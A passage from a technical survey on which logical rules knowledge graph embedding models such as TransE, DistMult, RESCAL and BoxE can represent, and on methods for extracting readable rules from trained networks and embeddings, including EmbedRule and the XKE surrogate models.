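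**Hierarchy.** If TransE counts a fact as true only when its error is zero, it can make "capital of" imply "located in" only by giving both relations the same vector. Every place is then the capital of whatever it is located in. DistMult and RESCAL can avoid this by using the same matrix for both relations and setting a lower score threshold for "located in". If "capital of" requires a score of 8 and "located in" a score of 5, every capital is located in its country, but a city that scores 6 is located in the country without being its capital.

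**Intersection.** DistMult and RESCAL can represent an intersection rule by adding the matrices and thresholds for r₁ and r₂ to get those for r₃. If M₃ = M₁ + M₂, and the scores for r₁ and r₂ are at least 3 and 4, then the score for r₃ is at least 7. Neither condition alone is sufficient unless one matrix is a multiple of the other. This construction also works with DistMult's diagonal matrices, although Abboud and colleagues list intersection as impossible for that model. They also say TransE can represent intersection, but at zero error x + r₁ = y and x + r₂ = y can both hold only if r₁ = r₂.

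A **composition** rule has the form r₁(x, y) ∧ r₂(y, z) ⇒ r₃(x, z). TransE can represent it by setting r₃ = r₁ + r₂. Composition is harder for DistMult and RESCAL, because the middle entity y can be any vector. For fixed x and z, r₁(x, y) requires the dot product of y with M₁ᵀx to reach one threshold, and r₂(y, z) requires its dot product with M₂z to reach another. Unless M₁ᵀx and M₂z lie on the same line, some y meets both requirements, so r₃ must hold for practically every pair (x, z).

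Pavlović and Sallinger (2022) say in *ExpressivE* that bilinear models, the family that includes DistMult and RESCAL, cannot capture any notion of composition. This is right for practical purposes, although a model can do so if each score is a single number from the head times a single number from the tail. Suppose the scores are x₁·y₂ for "born in", y₂·z₃ for "located in" and x₁·z₃ for "nationality", with thresholds of 1, 1 and 0. If the first two products are positive, x₁, y₂ and z₃ have the same sign, so the third is positive too. Such a model has little practical use because signs can divide countries into only two groups, so at least two of any three countries have the same possible citizens. Multiplying relation matrices can still help in searching for composition rules, but a close match between M₁M₂ and M₃ doesn't guarantee that the model obeys the rule.

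### What a threshold changes in TransE

A trained TransE model almost never reaches zero error, so the column with a tolerance is closer to practice. For each relation, the accepted differences t − h fill a ball of radius θ around r. The model can then represent hierarchy, because "capital of" and "located in" can share a centre while "located in" has the larger ball. It can also represent intersection, because the overlap of two balls can fit inside a third that contains neither of them.

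Symmetry improves less. The ball must be symmetric about 0, so its centre r is still 0. Ana and Ben no longer need to coincide, but each is at distance 0 from themselves, so the model accepts (Ben, married to, Ben). A single mutual pair is enough to cause this. If the model accepts both (Ana, married to, Ben) and (Ben, married to, Ana), the two differences are opposites and their midpoint is 0. A ball that contains two points also contains their midpoint, so the model accepts self-marriage. It does so for every entity e, because (e, r, e) always scores −‖r‖.

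This flaw is visible on WN18RR, where several relations are symmetric. TransE ranks the correct entity first for only 1.3% of test questions (Hits@1), but in the top three for 40.1%. *Capturing Knowledge Graphs and Rules with Octagon Embeddings* (Charpenay and Schockaert, 2024) found that TransE-like models wrongly rank the triple (e, r, e) first for most WN18RR relations. Also restricting the sum of the head and tail coordinates, with learned weights, raised Hits@1 from 1.6% to 43.6%.

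Composition gets harder with a tolerance, because errors add up along a chain. Suppose TransE has one coordinate, with "born in" = 2, "located in" = 3 and "nationality" = 5, and a tolerance of 1 for each. Put Dora at 0, Leeds at 2.8 and the UK at 6.6:

| Triple | Head + relation | Tail | Error | Accepted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (Dora, born in, Leeds) | 2 | 2.8 | 0.8 | yes |
| (Leeds, located in, UK) | 5.8 | 6.6 | 0.8 | yes |
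| (Dora, nationality, UK) | 5 | 6.6 | 1.6 | no |

The rule fails in the model even though the relation vectors satisfy 2 + 3 = 5 exactly. The tolerance for "nationality" must be at least 1 + 1 = 2 to guarantee the conclusion, and more if the vectors don't add up exactly. A rule body with five relations would need a tolerance of 5, which may let in many false conclusions. The problem is worse for transitive relations such as "located in" (Leeds is in Yorkshire and Yorkshire is in the UK, so Leeds is in the UK). Capturing transitivity requires r + r = r and θ + θ ≤ θ, so r and θ must both be 0, and all three places must have the same embedding.

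TransE also cannot distinguish the order of the conditions in a rule's body, whatever the tolerance, because r₁ + r₂ = r₂ + r₁. If it captures "parent of(x, y) ∧ married to(y, z) ⇒ parent-in-law of(x, z)", it also captures the rule with the conditions swapped, "married to(x, y) ∧ parent of(y, z) ⇒ parent-in-law of(x, z)". If Ana is married to Ben and they have a daughter, Clara, the swapped rule wrongly implies that Ana is Clara's mother-in-law.

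### Rules that bilinear models cannot hold together

A knowledge base usually follows many rules, and a model that can capture each of them may be unable to capture them all together. Gutiérrez-Basulto and Schockaert prove this for hierarchy rules in bilinear models. If r₁ implies r₂, then their matrices must satisfy M₁ = αM₂ for some number α ≥ 0. This is because, for a fixed head x, the tails that r₁ accepts form a half-space (everything on one side of a flat boundary), and one half-space fits inside another only if their boundaries are parallel. This must be true for every head and, by the same argument, for every tail, so the matrices can differ only in scale.

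To represent both "father of ⇒ parent of" and "mother of ⇒ parent of", a model must, apart from trivial cases, make the matrices for "father of" and "mother of" positive multiples of the matrix for "parent of". The three relations then differ only in how high the "parent of" score must be. If the cut-offs are 8 for fathers, 6 for mothers and 5 for parents, every father is also a mother, and swapping the first two cut-offs makes every mother a father. Adding coordinates does not help, because the proof holds for any number of them, d. The result covers RESCAL, DistMult and ComplEx.

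TransE with tolerances doesn't have this particular problem, since two separate balls can fit inside a larger one. NTN doesn't have it either, though Abboud and colleagues and Pavlović and Sallinger leave neural models out of their analyses. Suppose one slice of NTN computes a number a for fatherhood and another computes m for motherhood, and the model accepts "father of" when a ≥ 1 and "mother of" when m ≥ 1. Let the score for "parent of" be tanh(a) + tanh(m). Since tanh(1) > 0.76 and tanh never goes below −1, the score is above −0.24 whenever a ≥ 1 or m ≥ 1. A threshold of −0.24 therefore accepts all fathers and all mothers without making either relation imply the other. It rejects pairs with a = m = −1, which score −1.52.

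### Models built from regions

Gutiérrez-Basulto and Schockaert also proposed a remedy in which the regions are chosen directly instead of derived from a score function. They proved that convex regions (regions without dents or holes) can capture any consistent set of path rules. However, their construction uses one coordinate per entity, and Pavlović, Sallinger and Schockaert (2024) note in *Differentiable Reasoning about Knowledge Graphs with Region-based Graph Neural Networks* that learning arbitrary convex regions is not feasible in high dimensions. Later models therefore use simple shapes, which limit the rules they can represent.

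BoxE gives each entity a position and a "bump", a vector that shifts the other entity in the triple. Each relation has two boxes. The model accepts a triple if the head's position plus the tail's bump falls in the head box, and the tail's position plus the head's bump falls in the tail box. The boxes for "father of" and "mother of" can lie side by side inside those for "parent of", an arrangement no bilinear model can reproduce. But BoxE can capture composition only trivially. Charpenay and Schockaert explain that a chain from x through y to z restricts x's position relative to z's position, while the boxes for the conclusion restrict x's position only relative to z's bump.

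Abboud and colleagues also claimed that BoxE captures every consistent set of rules made from the other patterns in the table and two kinds of exclusion, such as "no one is both parent and spouse of the same person". Charpenay and Schockaert disproved this with a set of hierarchy, intersection and exclusion rules that BoxE cannot capture without also capturing an unwanted hierarchy rule. This happens because of how convex shapes overlap. For example, if every two of three intervals on a line overlap, all three share a point, so intervals cannot allow any two of three properties to occur together while excluding all three at once.

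ExpressivE, the model of Pavlović and Sallinger, pairs the i-th number of the head with the i-th number of the tail and requires the resulting point to lie in a parallelogram. It can capture both hierarchy and composition. But composing two parallelograms does not always give a parallelogram, so checking rules takes a lot of computation, and nobody has established which sets of composition rules the model can capture. Charpenay and Schockaert chose octagons with fixed angles because composing two of them gives another octagon. Their model captures sets of path rules as long as no relation appears twice in any rule that follows from the set. It fails on the rules that two steps of "parent of" imply "grandparent of" and two steps of "grandparent of" imply "great-great-grandparent of", because any octagon model that captures both also captures some composition rule that doesn't follow from them.

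ReshufflE, the model of Pavlović and colleagues, compares different coordinates. Suppose "born in(x, y)" requires x₁ ≤ y₂, "located in(y, z)" requires y₂ ≤ z₃, and "nationality(x, z)" requires x₁ ≤ z₃. Then the first two inequalities imply the third. Chaining inequalities adds no error, unlike chaining relations in TransE, and the order of the relations matters because the coordinates have to match. Using many such comparisons, ReshufflE can capture any set of path rules for a fixed number of inference steps. It may wrongly accept a given triple, but the chance of this shrinks as coordinates are added. Without a limit on the steps, its construction cannot handle some recursive rules, such as "r₁(x, y) ∧ r₂(y, z) ∧ r₁(z, u) ⇒ r₂(x, u)", which requires as many r₁ steps before the r₂ step as after it.

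Researchers are still trying new shapes. *Knowledge Graph Embeddings with Representing Relations as Annular Sectors* (2025) represents relations as slices of rings and reports the best Hits@1 and MRR in its comparison on YAGO3-10, a large sample of YAGO. *BoxLitE* (2026) uses convex optimisation to look for an embedding that is faithful to a knowledge base and its rules.

### Does training find the rules a model can capture?

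A model that can capture a rule will not necessarily learn it in training. Pavlović and colleagues describe this ability only as a necessary condition for learning the rule. Abboud and colleagues tested BoxE on SportsNELL, a part of NELL with known rules about its relations. They trained it on 90% of the facts and tested it on the remaining facts and everything the rules imply from the full set. Ordinary training gave a Hits@10 of 78.0%, and building the rules into the boxes raised it to 99.7%. Ordinary training had therefore missed much of what the rules imply, even though BoxE can represent them.

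Extra capacity can make predictions worse. Pavlović and Sallinger tested a version of ExpressivE with all widths set to zero, so that it could not capture hierarchy. On WN18RR, MRR fell from 0.508 to 0.482, but on FB15k-237 it rose from 0.333 to 0.350. They suggest that FB15k-237 contains few hierarchy patterns.

A model can predict well without capturing the relevant rules. BoxE cannot capture composition, but its MRR on FB15k-237, which contains several composition patterns, is 0.337, against 0.332 for TransE. One possible reason is that a model can satisfy a rule for its actual entities without capturing it for all vectors. *Pattern Over-Generalization of Knowledge Graph Embedding* (2026) writes composition as (A₂A₁ − A₃)X = 0, where the A's are relation matrices and X contains the entity vectors. If those vectors occupy only part of the space, the equation can hold even though A₂A₁ and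 A₃ differ. A rule extracted from such a model would match the model's behavior on the current entities but could fail for a new one.

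## Reading rules from a network's parameters

A researcher who knows which rules a type of model can represent still has to find out which rules a particular trained model follows. Researchers faced this problem with ordinary neural networks long before embedding models became common. Zhou (2004), in *Rule Extraction*, traces the field to a routine that Gallant published in 1988 for extracting if-then rules from a simple network. El Mekkaoui, Benabbou and Berrado (2023), in *Rule-Extraction Methods From Feedforward Neural Networks*, reviewed 89 papers and found that most of the methods suit shallow networks, which have few layers.

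### Types of method and four criteria

*Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules* (Andrews, Diederich and Tickle, 1995) sorts the methods by how much of the network's interior they use, and most later surveys follow it. Decompositional methods turn the weights of each neuron into rules, then join these into rules that lead from the network's inputs to its outputs. Pedagogical methods use only the network's outputs. An example is the decision-tree program TREPAN, from *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* (Craven and Shavlik, 1995). Eclectic methods combine the two approaches by examining the neurons but writing rules that link inputs to outputs directly.

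The same survey set out four criteria for judging the extracted rules, which Zhou defines as follows.

| Criterion | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | share of test examples that the rules classify correctly |
| Fidelity | share of test examples on which the rules agree with the network |
| Consistency | whether rules from separate training runs classify test examples alike |
| Comprehensibility | number of rules, and number of conditions per rule |

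Zhou points out that accuracy and fidelity conflict wherever the network is wrong. If a network classifies 90 of 100 test triples correctly, rules that match it on all 100 are only 90% accurate, and rules that classify all 100 correctly match it on only 90. Zhou advises ignoring fidelity when the goal is an accurate and readable classifier, and ignoring accuracy when the goal is to understand the network, because rules that are more accurate than the network can't show how it works.

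Consistency can also conflict with fidelity. Méroué and colleagues found that two training runs of the same embedding model often give different top answers, and two rule sets that each perfectly matched a different run would disagree just as often.

The word "distillation" can also refer to moving rules into a network. In *Neural-Symbolic Computing*, d'Avila Garcez, Gori and colleagues (2019) describe a 2016 method by Hu and colleagues in which symbolic knowledge from a trained "teacher" network constrains the training of a "student" network. In *Symbolic Knowledge Extraction and Injection with Sub-symbolic Predictors*, Ciatto, Sabbatini and colleagues (2024) call moving rules out of a network "extraction" and moving them in "injection", and count 132 extraction methods and 117 injection methods.

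### From one neuron to a rule

Suppose a neuron has three inputs, A, B and C, each either 1 (true) or 0 (false). Their weights are 3, 3 and 2, and the neuron fires if the weighted sum is at least 5. A decompositional method searches for the smallest sets of true inputs that guarantee firing.

| True inputs | Weighted sum | Fires? |
|---|---|---|
| A alone, or B alone | 3 | no |
| C alone | 2 | no |
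| A and B | 6 | yes |
| A and C | 5 | yes |
| B and C | 5 | yes |
| A, B and C | 8 | yes, but any two are enough |

This gives three rules with two conditions each: A ∧ B, A ∧ C and B ∧ C all imply that the neuron fires. A single rule can replace them: the neuron fires if at least 2 of {A, B, C} are true. This is called an M-of-N rule. It is correct for all eight combinations of inputs. It omits A's larger weight relative to C because the difference never affects the output at this threshold. If the threshold were 5.5 instead, the only rule would be A ∧ B.

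A negative weight becomes a negated condition. If A, B, C and D have weights of 3, 3, 3 and −3 and the threshold is still 5, the neuron fires when at least 3 of {A, B, C, not D} hold. Without the M-of-N form, this condition takes four rules to write, and "at least 10 of 20" takes 184,756.

Towell and Shavlik (1993), in *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks*, compared the two forms. Their Subset program searches for sets of weights that together exceed a neuron's threshold. The number of possible sets doubles with each additional input, so they had to cap the number of rules per neuron. Saito and Nakano had earlier limited a similar program to four conditions per rule and still got more than 400 rules for one output of a network.

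Towell and Shavlik's other program, MofN, first groups similar weights and replaces each weight with its group's average. It drops groups that cannot change whether the neuron fires, or that are not needed for any training example, then retrains the thresholds and writes out what remains as rules. In one of their examples, a neuron has three weights of about 6.1 and four of about 1.1. If it fires at a total of 11, say, the small weights never matter, because all four plus one large weight come to only 10.5, while two large weights alone come to 12.2. The rule is therefore "at least 2 of the 3 heavily weighted inputs".

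They tested both programs on recognising promoters, which are short DNA sequences that start the expression of a gene, and on finding splice junctions, where superfluous DNA is cut out. The table shows how often the rules agreed with the network on its training examples.

| | Subset | MofN |
|---|---|---|
| Promoters, all examples | 87% | 99% |
| Promoters, where the network was wrong | 24% | 10% |
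| Splice junctions, all examples | 86% | 93% |
| Splice junctions, where the network was wrong | 38% | 31% |

Subset extracted 322 rules for promoters and 364 for splice junctions. The MofN rule set that Towell and Shavlik print for promoters has nine rules, extracted from a network with about 3,000 connections. MofN was clearly better overall, but its rules reproduced few of the network's mistakes. This hardly affects the overall figure because a network makes few mistakes on its own training examples, but the rules would be little help to someone trying to find out why the network makes those mistakes.

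These networks were also unusually easy to read. Towell and Shavlik built them from biologists' rules before training, so the hidden neurons already had names such as "minus 35", which refers to a region where a protein binds to the DNA. Towell and Shavlik also assumed that every neuron is either almost fully on or almost fully off.

### What happened in deeper networks

In a network with several layers, a rule about a hidden neuron means little until its conditions are restated in terms of the network's inputs. *Explanation Methods in Deep Learning* (2018) describes a method by Zilke and colleagues that extracts rules for each layer and then merges them. Merging can quickly increase the number of rules. Suppose each input of the "2 of 3" neuron above is the output of another "2 of 3" neuron with three inputs of its own. Without the M-of-N form, describing the top neuron takes 27 rules with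 four conditions each. Adding another such layer raises this to 2,187 rules with eight conditions each.

Errors can also build up from layer to layer. Tran and d'Avila Garcez (2018), in *Deep Logic Networks*, extracted rules from deep belief networks, whose layers learn one after another. Each hidden neuron gets one rule with a confidence value c. The program sets c to the average size of the neuron's weights, ignoring their signs, and drops any input whose weight is no larger than half of c. It repeats this until nothing changes. For weights of 3, 3, 2 and −0.5, c starts at about 2.1, so the last input drops out. The new average is about 2.7, the other three inputs stay, and the rule is

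2.7 : h ↔ A ∧ B ∧ C,

where ↔ means "if and only if". To apply the rule, the program multiplies c by the sum of the inputs, so in effect it has rounded the weights 3, 3, 2 and −0.5 to 2.7, 2.7, 2.7 and 0.

This rounding did little harm in a single layer. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digit images, a separate classifier was 98.55% accurate when given the output of a layer with 500 neurons, and 98.53% accurate when given the output of that layer's rules. Converting whole networks with two hidden layers did much more harm, with the rules losing an average of 15.3% in accuracy across 155 networks. Tran and d'Avila Garcez reduced the loss to 9.3% by using the rules' accuracy, instead of the network's, to decide when to slow down and stop training. This makes the rules more faithful partly by changing the network, so it can't help with a model that someone else has already trained.

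Odense and d'Avila Garcez (2020), in *Layerwise Knowledge Extraction from Deep Convolutional Networks*, tested each layer separately. They fed it the network's real values, not the output of earlier rules, so errors could not build up. For each neuron, their program orders the inputs by the size of their weights and tries every M-of-N rule on the first N inputs, for every N. It chooses the rule with the lowest value of

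E + βC,

where E is the share of examples on which the rule and the neuron disagree, C measures the length of the rule, and β sets how heavily length counts.

Odense and d'Avila Garcez often found no rule for an inner neuron that was both short and accurate. The final layer was far easier to describe, and on MNIST quite short rules agreed with it 98.7% of the time. The layer just below it was the hardest. They believe that many of that layer's inputs matter too little individually to appear in a rule but have a significant effect together. RESCAL could well have the same problem, since its score at 100 dimensions is a sum of 10,000 products.

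### EmbedRule: composing relations

Embedding models also lack readable inputs. A neuron-level method applied to NTN, for example, would produce rules such as "if coordinate 7 is high and coordinate 12 is low, accept the triple". Relations do have names, however, and each has its own vector or matrix. EmbedRule, which Yang and colleagues introduced together with DistMult, compares whole relation embeddings and never turns a coordinate into a condition. For each relation that could be the conclusion of a rule, it works as follows:

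1. List the chains of two or three relations whose entity types fit. The chain must start from entities that can be heads of the conclusion and end at entities that can be its tails. Neighbouring relations must share entities where they meet.
2. Compose the embeddings along each chain, by adding the vectors for TransE or multiplying the matrices for RESCAL and DistMult.
3. Measure the distance from the result to the conclusion's own embedding. For matrices, this is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between entries. Keep the 100 nearest chains, and discard any beyond a fixed maximum distance.
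4. Sort the remaining chains by distance, find the largest gap between one distance and the next, and discard everything after it.

A relation may not appear twice in the same rule. This excludes some useful rules, such as the rule that a parent's parent is a grandparent, and all rules for transitive relations.

In the family knowledge base, the type filter alone finds the rule for nationality. The other four relations form 12 ordered pairs, and the filter leaves only "born in, then located in", because of the four, only "born in" leads from a person to a city and only "located in" ends at a country.

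In a larger knowledge base, more chains pass the filter. Suppose a TransE model represents "nationality" as (2, −1) and "located in" as (1.4, −1.8), and has four relations that lead from people to cities.

| First relation | Its vector | Sum with "located in" | Distance to nationality |
|---|---|---|---|
| born in | (0.5, 1) | (1.9, −0.8) | 0.22 |
| died in | (0.3, 0.4) | (1.7, −1.4) | 0.50 |
| studied in | (−1, 2) | (0.4, 0.2) | 2.00 |
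| worked in | (2, 2.3) | (3.4, 0.5) | 2.05 |

The largest gap is between 0.50 and 2.00, so EmbedRule keeps the rules based on where a person was born and where they died. The cut-off depends on which other chains are in the list. If the list contained just the first two chains, the only gap would be between them, and EmbedRule would drop "died in".

### The test on Freebase

Yang and colleagues tested EmbedRule on FB15k-401, which contains the FB15k relations with at least 100 training examples. They removed equivalent relations and those with only one possible head or tail, which left 373 relations and 485,741 training facts. EmbedRule started with more than two million candidate chains and kept about 3,900 rules with two conditions and about 2,000 with three. For comparison, they ran the rule miner AMIE, which found 3,952 path rules with two conditions.

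They compared the rule sets by precision, the share of a rule set's new predictions that are correct. They estimated it by counting a prediction as correct if it appeared in the held-out test data. Since true facts may be missing from the test data too, they also checked each method's top 30 unseen predictions by hand against Wikipedia.

The result curves cover up to 10,000 predictions. For rules with two conditions, EmbedRule had consistently higher precision than AMIE when it used RESCAL's formula or DistMult, with or without pre-trained entity vectors. Adding TransE vectors generally worked less well than multiplying matrices. For example, one rule infers the currency of a film's budget from the region where its distributor operates. DistMult placed this rule's combined conditions nearest to the conclusion of all the candidates, while TransE placed them so far away that EmbedRule discarded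 the rule. All the versions with matrices found the rule that a television programme is in the official language of its country of origin, but AMIE missed it.

For rules with three conditions, RESCAL's formula beat both TransE and plain DistMult over the first 1,000 predictions. These longer rules were very precise at the top of the ranking, but some make poor explanations. One published rule infers a film's language from the language spoken by a friend of one of its actors. Such a rule can often be right just because one language dominates the data.

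### Do the assumptions hold?

TransE vectors can be added because if x + r₁ is close to y, and y + r₂ is close to z, then x + r₁ + r₂ should be close to z. However, the errors in the two steps add up. EmbedRule would give the nationality rule in the earlier one-coordinate example a distance of 0, even though that model breaks the rule for Dora.

Multiplying matrices requires stronger assumptions. Yang and colleagues assume that entity vectors have length 1, that multiplying a head's vector by a relation's matrix gives another vector of length 1, and that true triples score about 1. Two vectors of length 1 have a dot product close to 1 only if they are nearly identical, so for a true triple the product must be close to the tail's vector. Multiplying by the next relation's matrix then gives approximately the vector of the next entity in the chain.

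They admit in a footnote that these assumptions may not hold in their implementation. Their training program rescales every entity vector to length 1 after each step, but a matrix can still stretch or shrink the vectors it multiplies. The loss also depends only on the difference between the scores of true and corrupted triples, so true triples could just as well score 5 as 1.

If the assumptions held exactly, DistMult would be nearly useless. A diagonal matrix preserves the length of every vector only if each diagonal entry is 1 or −1. Multiplying a vector by such a matrix twice returns the original vector, so two steps of "parent of" would lead from a grandmother back to herself. Each head would also lead to a single tail vector, so all of a person's children would have the same embedding.

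Another weakness of the distance between matrices is that it depends on their scale. Doubling a relation's matrix doubles all its scores but doesn't change how it ranks candidate tails. Suppose the product for a chain has diagonal entries 1 and 2. A relation with entries 2 and 4 ranks candidates in the same order as the product, but its distance from the product is 2.24. A relation with entries 1.5 and 1 is only 1.12 away, even though it can reverse the order. For the head (1, 1), it scores the tail (1, 0) above (0, 1), whereas the product scores (0, 1) higher.

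EmbedRule avoids part of the problem of arbitrary axes. Rotating a whole RESCAL or TransE model rotates the composed embedding and the conclusion's embedding together, so the distance between them stays the same.

### Chains in the wrong order

DistMult's diagonal matrices have the same product in either order, just as TransE's vectors have the same sum. If "father of" has diagonal entries 2 and 0.5 and "mother of" has 1 and 3, both products have entries 2 and 1.5. TransE and DistMult therefore give the same composed embedding to "father of a mother", who is a maternal grandfather, and "mother of a father", who is a paternal grandmother. RESCAL's full matrices usually give different products. The problem grows with the length of the chain, since three relations can be ordered in six ways and TransE and DistMult give all six the same embedding. This may partly explain why RESCAL's formula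 did better with three conditions. Yang and colleagues attribute the advantage to the limits of diagonal matrices.

The type filter often removes the wrong order. "Located in, then born in" cannot imply nationality because "located in" starts from a city, not a person. The filter can also separate the two grandparents if the knowledge base records enough about who is a mother and who is a father, because no mother is also a grandfather. It fails when the same people can fill every position. For "parent-in-law of", the correct chain is "parent of, then married to", but "married to, then parent of" also passes the filter and is at exactly the same distance.

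EmbedRule then ranks the rules it has kept by their confidence, measured on the recorded facts. The swapped rule would make most married parents the parents-in-law of their own children, so it has low confidence and ranks low. This ranking is a sensible way to find true rules, but it can misrepresent the model. A TransE model that captures the correct parent-in-law rule must also capture the swapped one, so a faithful description of the model would include both.

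Yang and colleagues ranked AMIE's rules by the same confidence measure, so their comparison shows that the embeddings helped select better candidates. In Zhou's terms, they extracted rules using a network, to find accurate ones. They did not report how often the rules' predictions matched the embedding model's.

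## Training a rule model to imitate the embedding

EmbedRule has to add or multiply relation embeddings, so it has no obvious version for NTN. A pedagogical method avoids this problem by treating the model as a black box and training a readable surrogate to give the same answers. For a knowledge base, the recipe has four steps:

1. Choose a set of triples.
2. Record whether the embedding model accepts or rejects each one.
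3. Describe each triple by the relation paths that join its two entities.
4. Fit a model that gives each path a weight, so that the weights reproduce the recorded verdicts as closely as possible.

Each path is the body of a path rule, so the last step produces weighted rules. The table below shows the first three steps for the family knowledge base, using the predictions from the earlier TransE example and two of the possible paths.

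| Triple | Born in → located in | Parent of → nationality | TransE's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| (Ben, nationality, UK) | yes | no | accept |
| (Dora, nationality, UK) | yes | yes | accept |
| (Ben, nationality, Portugal) | no | yes | reject |
| (Ben, nationality, Leeds) | no | no | reject |

The first path matches all four verdicts, so it gets a large positive weight. The second occurs once with an acceptance and once with a rejection, so its weight is about zero. TransE itself does not use paths. *GFGE* (2026), a framework for classifying explanation methods, distinguishes a surrogate, whose rules come from analysing another model's inputs and outputs, from a rule list that makes its own predictions and shows the rule it actually used.

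A reasonable embedding model rejects most possible triples, so on a random sample, a surrogate that rejected every triple would have high fidelity but explain nothing. Researchers usually mix recorded triples with corrupted ones, and the fidelity they report depends on the mixture.

### Early surrogates for matrix factorisation

*Towards Extracting Faithful and Descriptive Representations of Latent Variable Models* (Sánchez, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2015) tried this approach on matrix factorisation. The model fills in a table with a row for each pair of entities and a column for each relation. Some columns are Freebase relations and others are phrases from text, such as "professor at". The model learns a vector for each row and column, and converts the dot product of a cell's row and column vectors into a number between 0 and 1. Counting every cell above 0.5 as true gave 39,864 facts across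 4,111 columns.

All the cells in a row concern the same two entities, so no paths were necessary. The first surrogate consisted of rules with one condition, such as "professor at(x, y) ⇒ employee at(x, y)". Sánchez and colleagues kept a rule if its two relations had a pointwise mutual information above 0.1, which left 4,086 rules. They made predictions by applying the rules repeatedly to the observed facts until no new facts followed.

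The second surrogate was a Bayesian network, a graph whose arrows carry probabilities. Learning a useful network of more than 4,000 relations without restrictions had proved extremely difficult, so each relation could depend directly on at most one other. In the resulting tree, "visit to" has a probability of 0.74 if "trip to" holds and about 0.002 if it does not.

The network reproduced the factorisation model's predictions on the test set much better than the rules did. Two of the published rules suggest why: "play" implies "win against", and "play" implies "lose to". Together they imply that any team that played another both beat it and lost to it, whereas a network can give each outcome a probability.

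The rules were easier to read, though, and they exposed a possible mistake. In one rule, "move to" implies Freebase's "contained by" relation, a connection the network did not include. Sánchez and colleagues treat this as an error in the factorisation model, but acknowledge that such explanations may not apply to the original model because the rules match it poorly. Confirming the error would require checking the factorisation model's scores for "contained by" on pairs with "move to".

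Sánchez Carmona and Riedel (2015) continued this work in *Extracting Interpretable Models from Matrix Factorization Models*. Sánchez Carmona lists decision trees, logic rules and Bayesian networks as the readable models in the two papers. *Explanation Mining* reports high fidelity for association rules trained on the output of a matrix factorisation recommender system.

### XKE and its two sources of paths

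TransE and RESCAL have a vector for each entity instead of each pair, so any two entities can form a triple. A surrogate for these models needs to select triples and describe how two entities are connected. Gusmão and colleagues designed XKE, short for "explaining knowledge embedding models", to do both.

XKE finds paths with subgraph feature extraction, a method that Gardner and Mitchell published in 2015. It starts random walks from both entities and joins walks that meet. For (Dora, nationality, UK), one walk might go from Dora to Leeds along "born in", and another from the UK to Leeds by following "located in" backwards. Joining them gives the path "born in, then located in". Each type of path is a yes-or-no feature. Gusmão and colleagues limited each path to four relations to keep the computation manageable.

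XKE then fits a logistic regression for each relation. For a given triple, it adds up the weights of the paths that are present, plus a constant called the bias:

s = bias + sum of the weights of the paths present.

It converts s into a probability of acceptance, 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), so a positive s means "accept". If no path is present, s equals the bias.

The two variants of XKE search for paths in different graphs. XKE-TRUE uses a graph of known facts, which in the experiments were TransE's training data. XKE-PRED uses a graph of triples that the embedding model accepts. Testing every possible triple would take too long, so XKE-PRED starts from the training data. For each accepted triple, it replaces the head and tail with every combination of their k nearest entities in the embedding space. An entity counts as one of its own neighbours, so k = 3 gives nine combinations. XKE-PRED keeps those that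 the model accepts. It needs the entity vectors to find neighbours, so it doesn't treat the model entirely as a black box.

XKE-TRUE shows which patterns in the recorded facts are associated with the model's predictions. For example, it might find that TransE tends to classify a nationality as true if the person was born in that country. XKE-PRED shows how the model's predictions relate to one another, so it could explain Dora's nationality by a marriage that TransE classifies as true but that appears nowhere in the data. Gusmão and colleagues describe XKE-PRED as analysing the model's internal coherence, and they developed XKE-TRUE for users who want to know how real-world patterns influence predictions.

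### How closely XKE matched TransE

Gusmão and colleagues tested both variants on TransE models of FB13 and NELL186, which classified 82.55% and 86.40% of test triples correctly. They trained the surrogates with two corrupted triples for each positive one. The table's last column is calculated from the three columns before it, assuming that all three refer to the same triples.

| Dataset and variant | Triples in graph | Examples with a path | Fidelity, all | Fidelity, with a path | Fidelity, no path |
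|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FB13, XKE-TRUE | 322,000 | 54.73% | 73.26% | 80.52% | 64% |
| FB13, XKE-PRED, k = 3 | 830,000 | 33.83% | 66.65% | 84.30% | 58% |
| FB13, XKE-PRED, k = 5 | 1,668,000 | 37.88% | 74.36% | 85.74% | 67% |
| FB13, XKE-PRED, k = 7 | 2,658,000 | 41.81% | 69.99% | 83.28% | 60% |
| NELL186, XKE-TRUE | 36,000 | 50.01% | 86.55% | 87.02% | 86% |
| NELL186, XKE-PRED, k = 3 | 196,000 | 39.39% | 77.00% | 85.00% | 72% |
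| NELL186, XKE-PRED, k = 5 | 524,000 | 45.57% | 74.94% | 83.07% | 68% |
| NELL186, XKE-PRED, k = 7 | 987,000 | 51.87% | 75.64% | 84.47% | 66% |

About half the examples in XKE-TRUE have no path, and the share is larger in most versions of XKE-PRED. For these examples, the only explanation is the bias, which is the same for every triple with that relation. On FB13, XKE is much more faithful for examples with a path. On NELL186, XKE-TRUE matches TransE almost as often without a path (86%) as with one (87.02%). This is probably because two randomly paired entities seldom have a path between them and TransE usually rejects such pairs, so a surrogate can do well by rejecting any triple without a path. The overall fidelity of 86.55% is therefore a poor guide to how many of TransE's verdicts the rules explain.

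The published figures also make it possible to work out how many of TransE's mistakes XKE reproduced. Each verdict is either right or wrong, so the share of triples on which both are right is

(fidelity + XKE's accuracy + TransE's accuracy − 1)/2.

On FB13, XKE-TRUE and TransE are both right on (0.7326 + 0.7343 + 0.8255 − 1)/2, or 64.6%, of triples. Subtracting this from the fidelity leaves 8.6% on which both are wrong. TransE is wrong on 17.45%, so XKE-TRUE reproduces about half of its mistakes, as random guessing would. On NELL186 it reproduces 41%. XKE-PRED reproduces slightly more, 55–57% on FB13 and 45–54% on NELL186, which is consistent with its closer dependence on the model. Towell and Shavlik's rules had the same weakness, which matters most to someone using the rules to debug the model.

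XKE-TRUE reached 89.10% accuracy on NELL186, higher than TransE. When the readable model is more accurate than the embedding, Gusmão and colleagues recommend training it on the true labels and using it for the predictions too.

### Francis II, Hypatia and three others

The clearest of the published explanations concerns Francis II of the Two Sicilies, whom TransE classifies as Roman Catholic. XKE-TRUE found three paths:

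| Part of the explanation | Weight |
|---|---|
| A parent has this religion | 2.456 |
| Someone who lists him as a spouse has this religion | 1.946 |
| Someone he lists as a spouse has this religion | 1.913 |
| Bias | 1.017 |
| Total | 7.332 |

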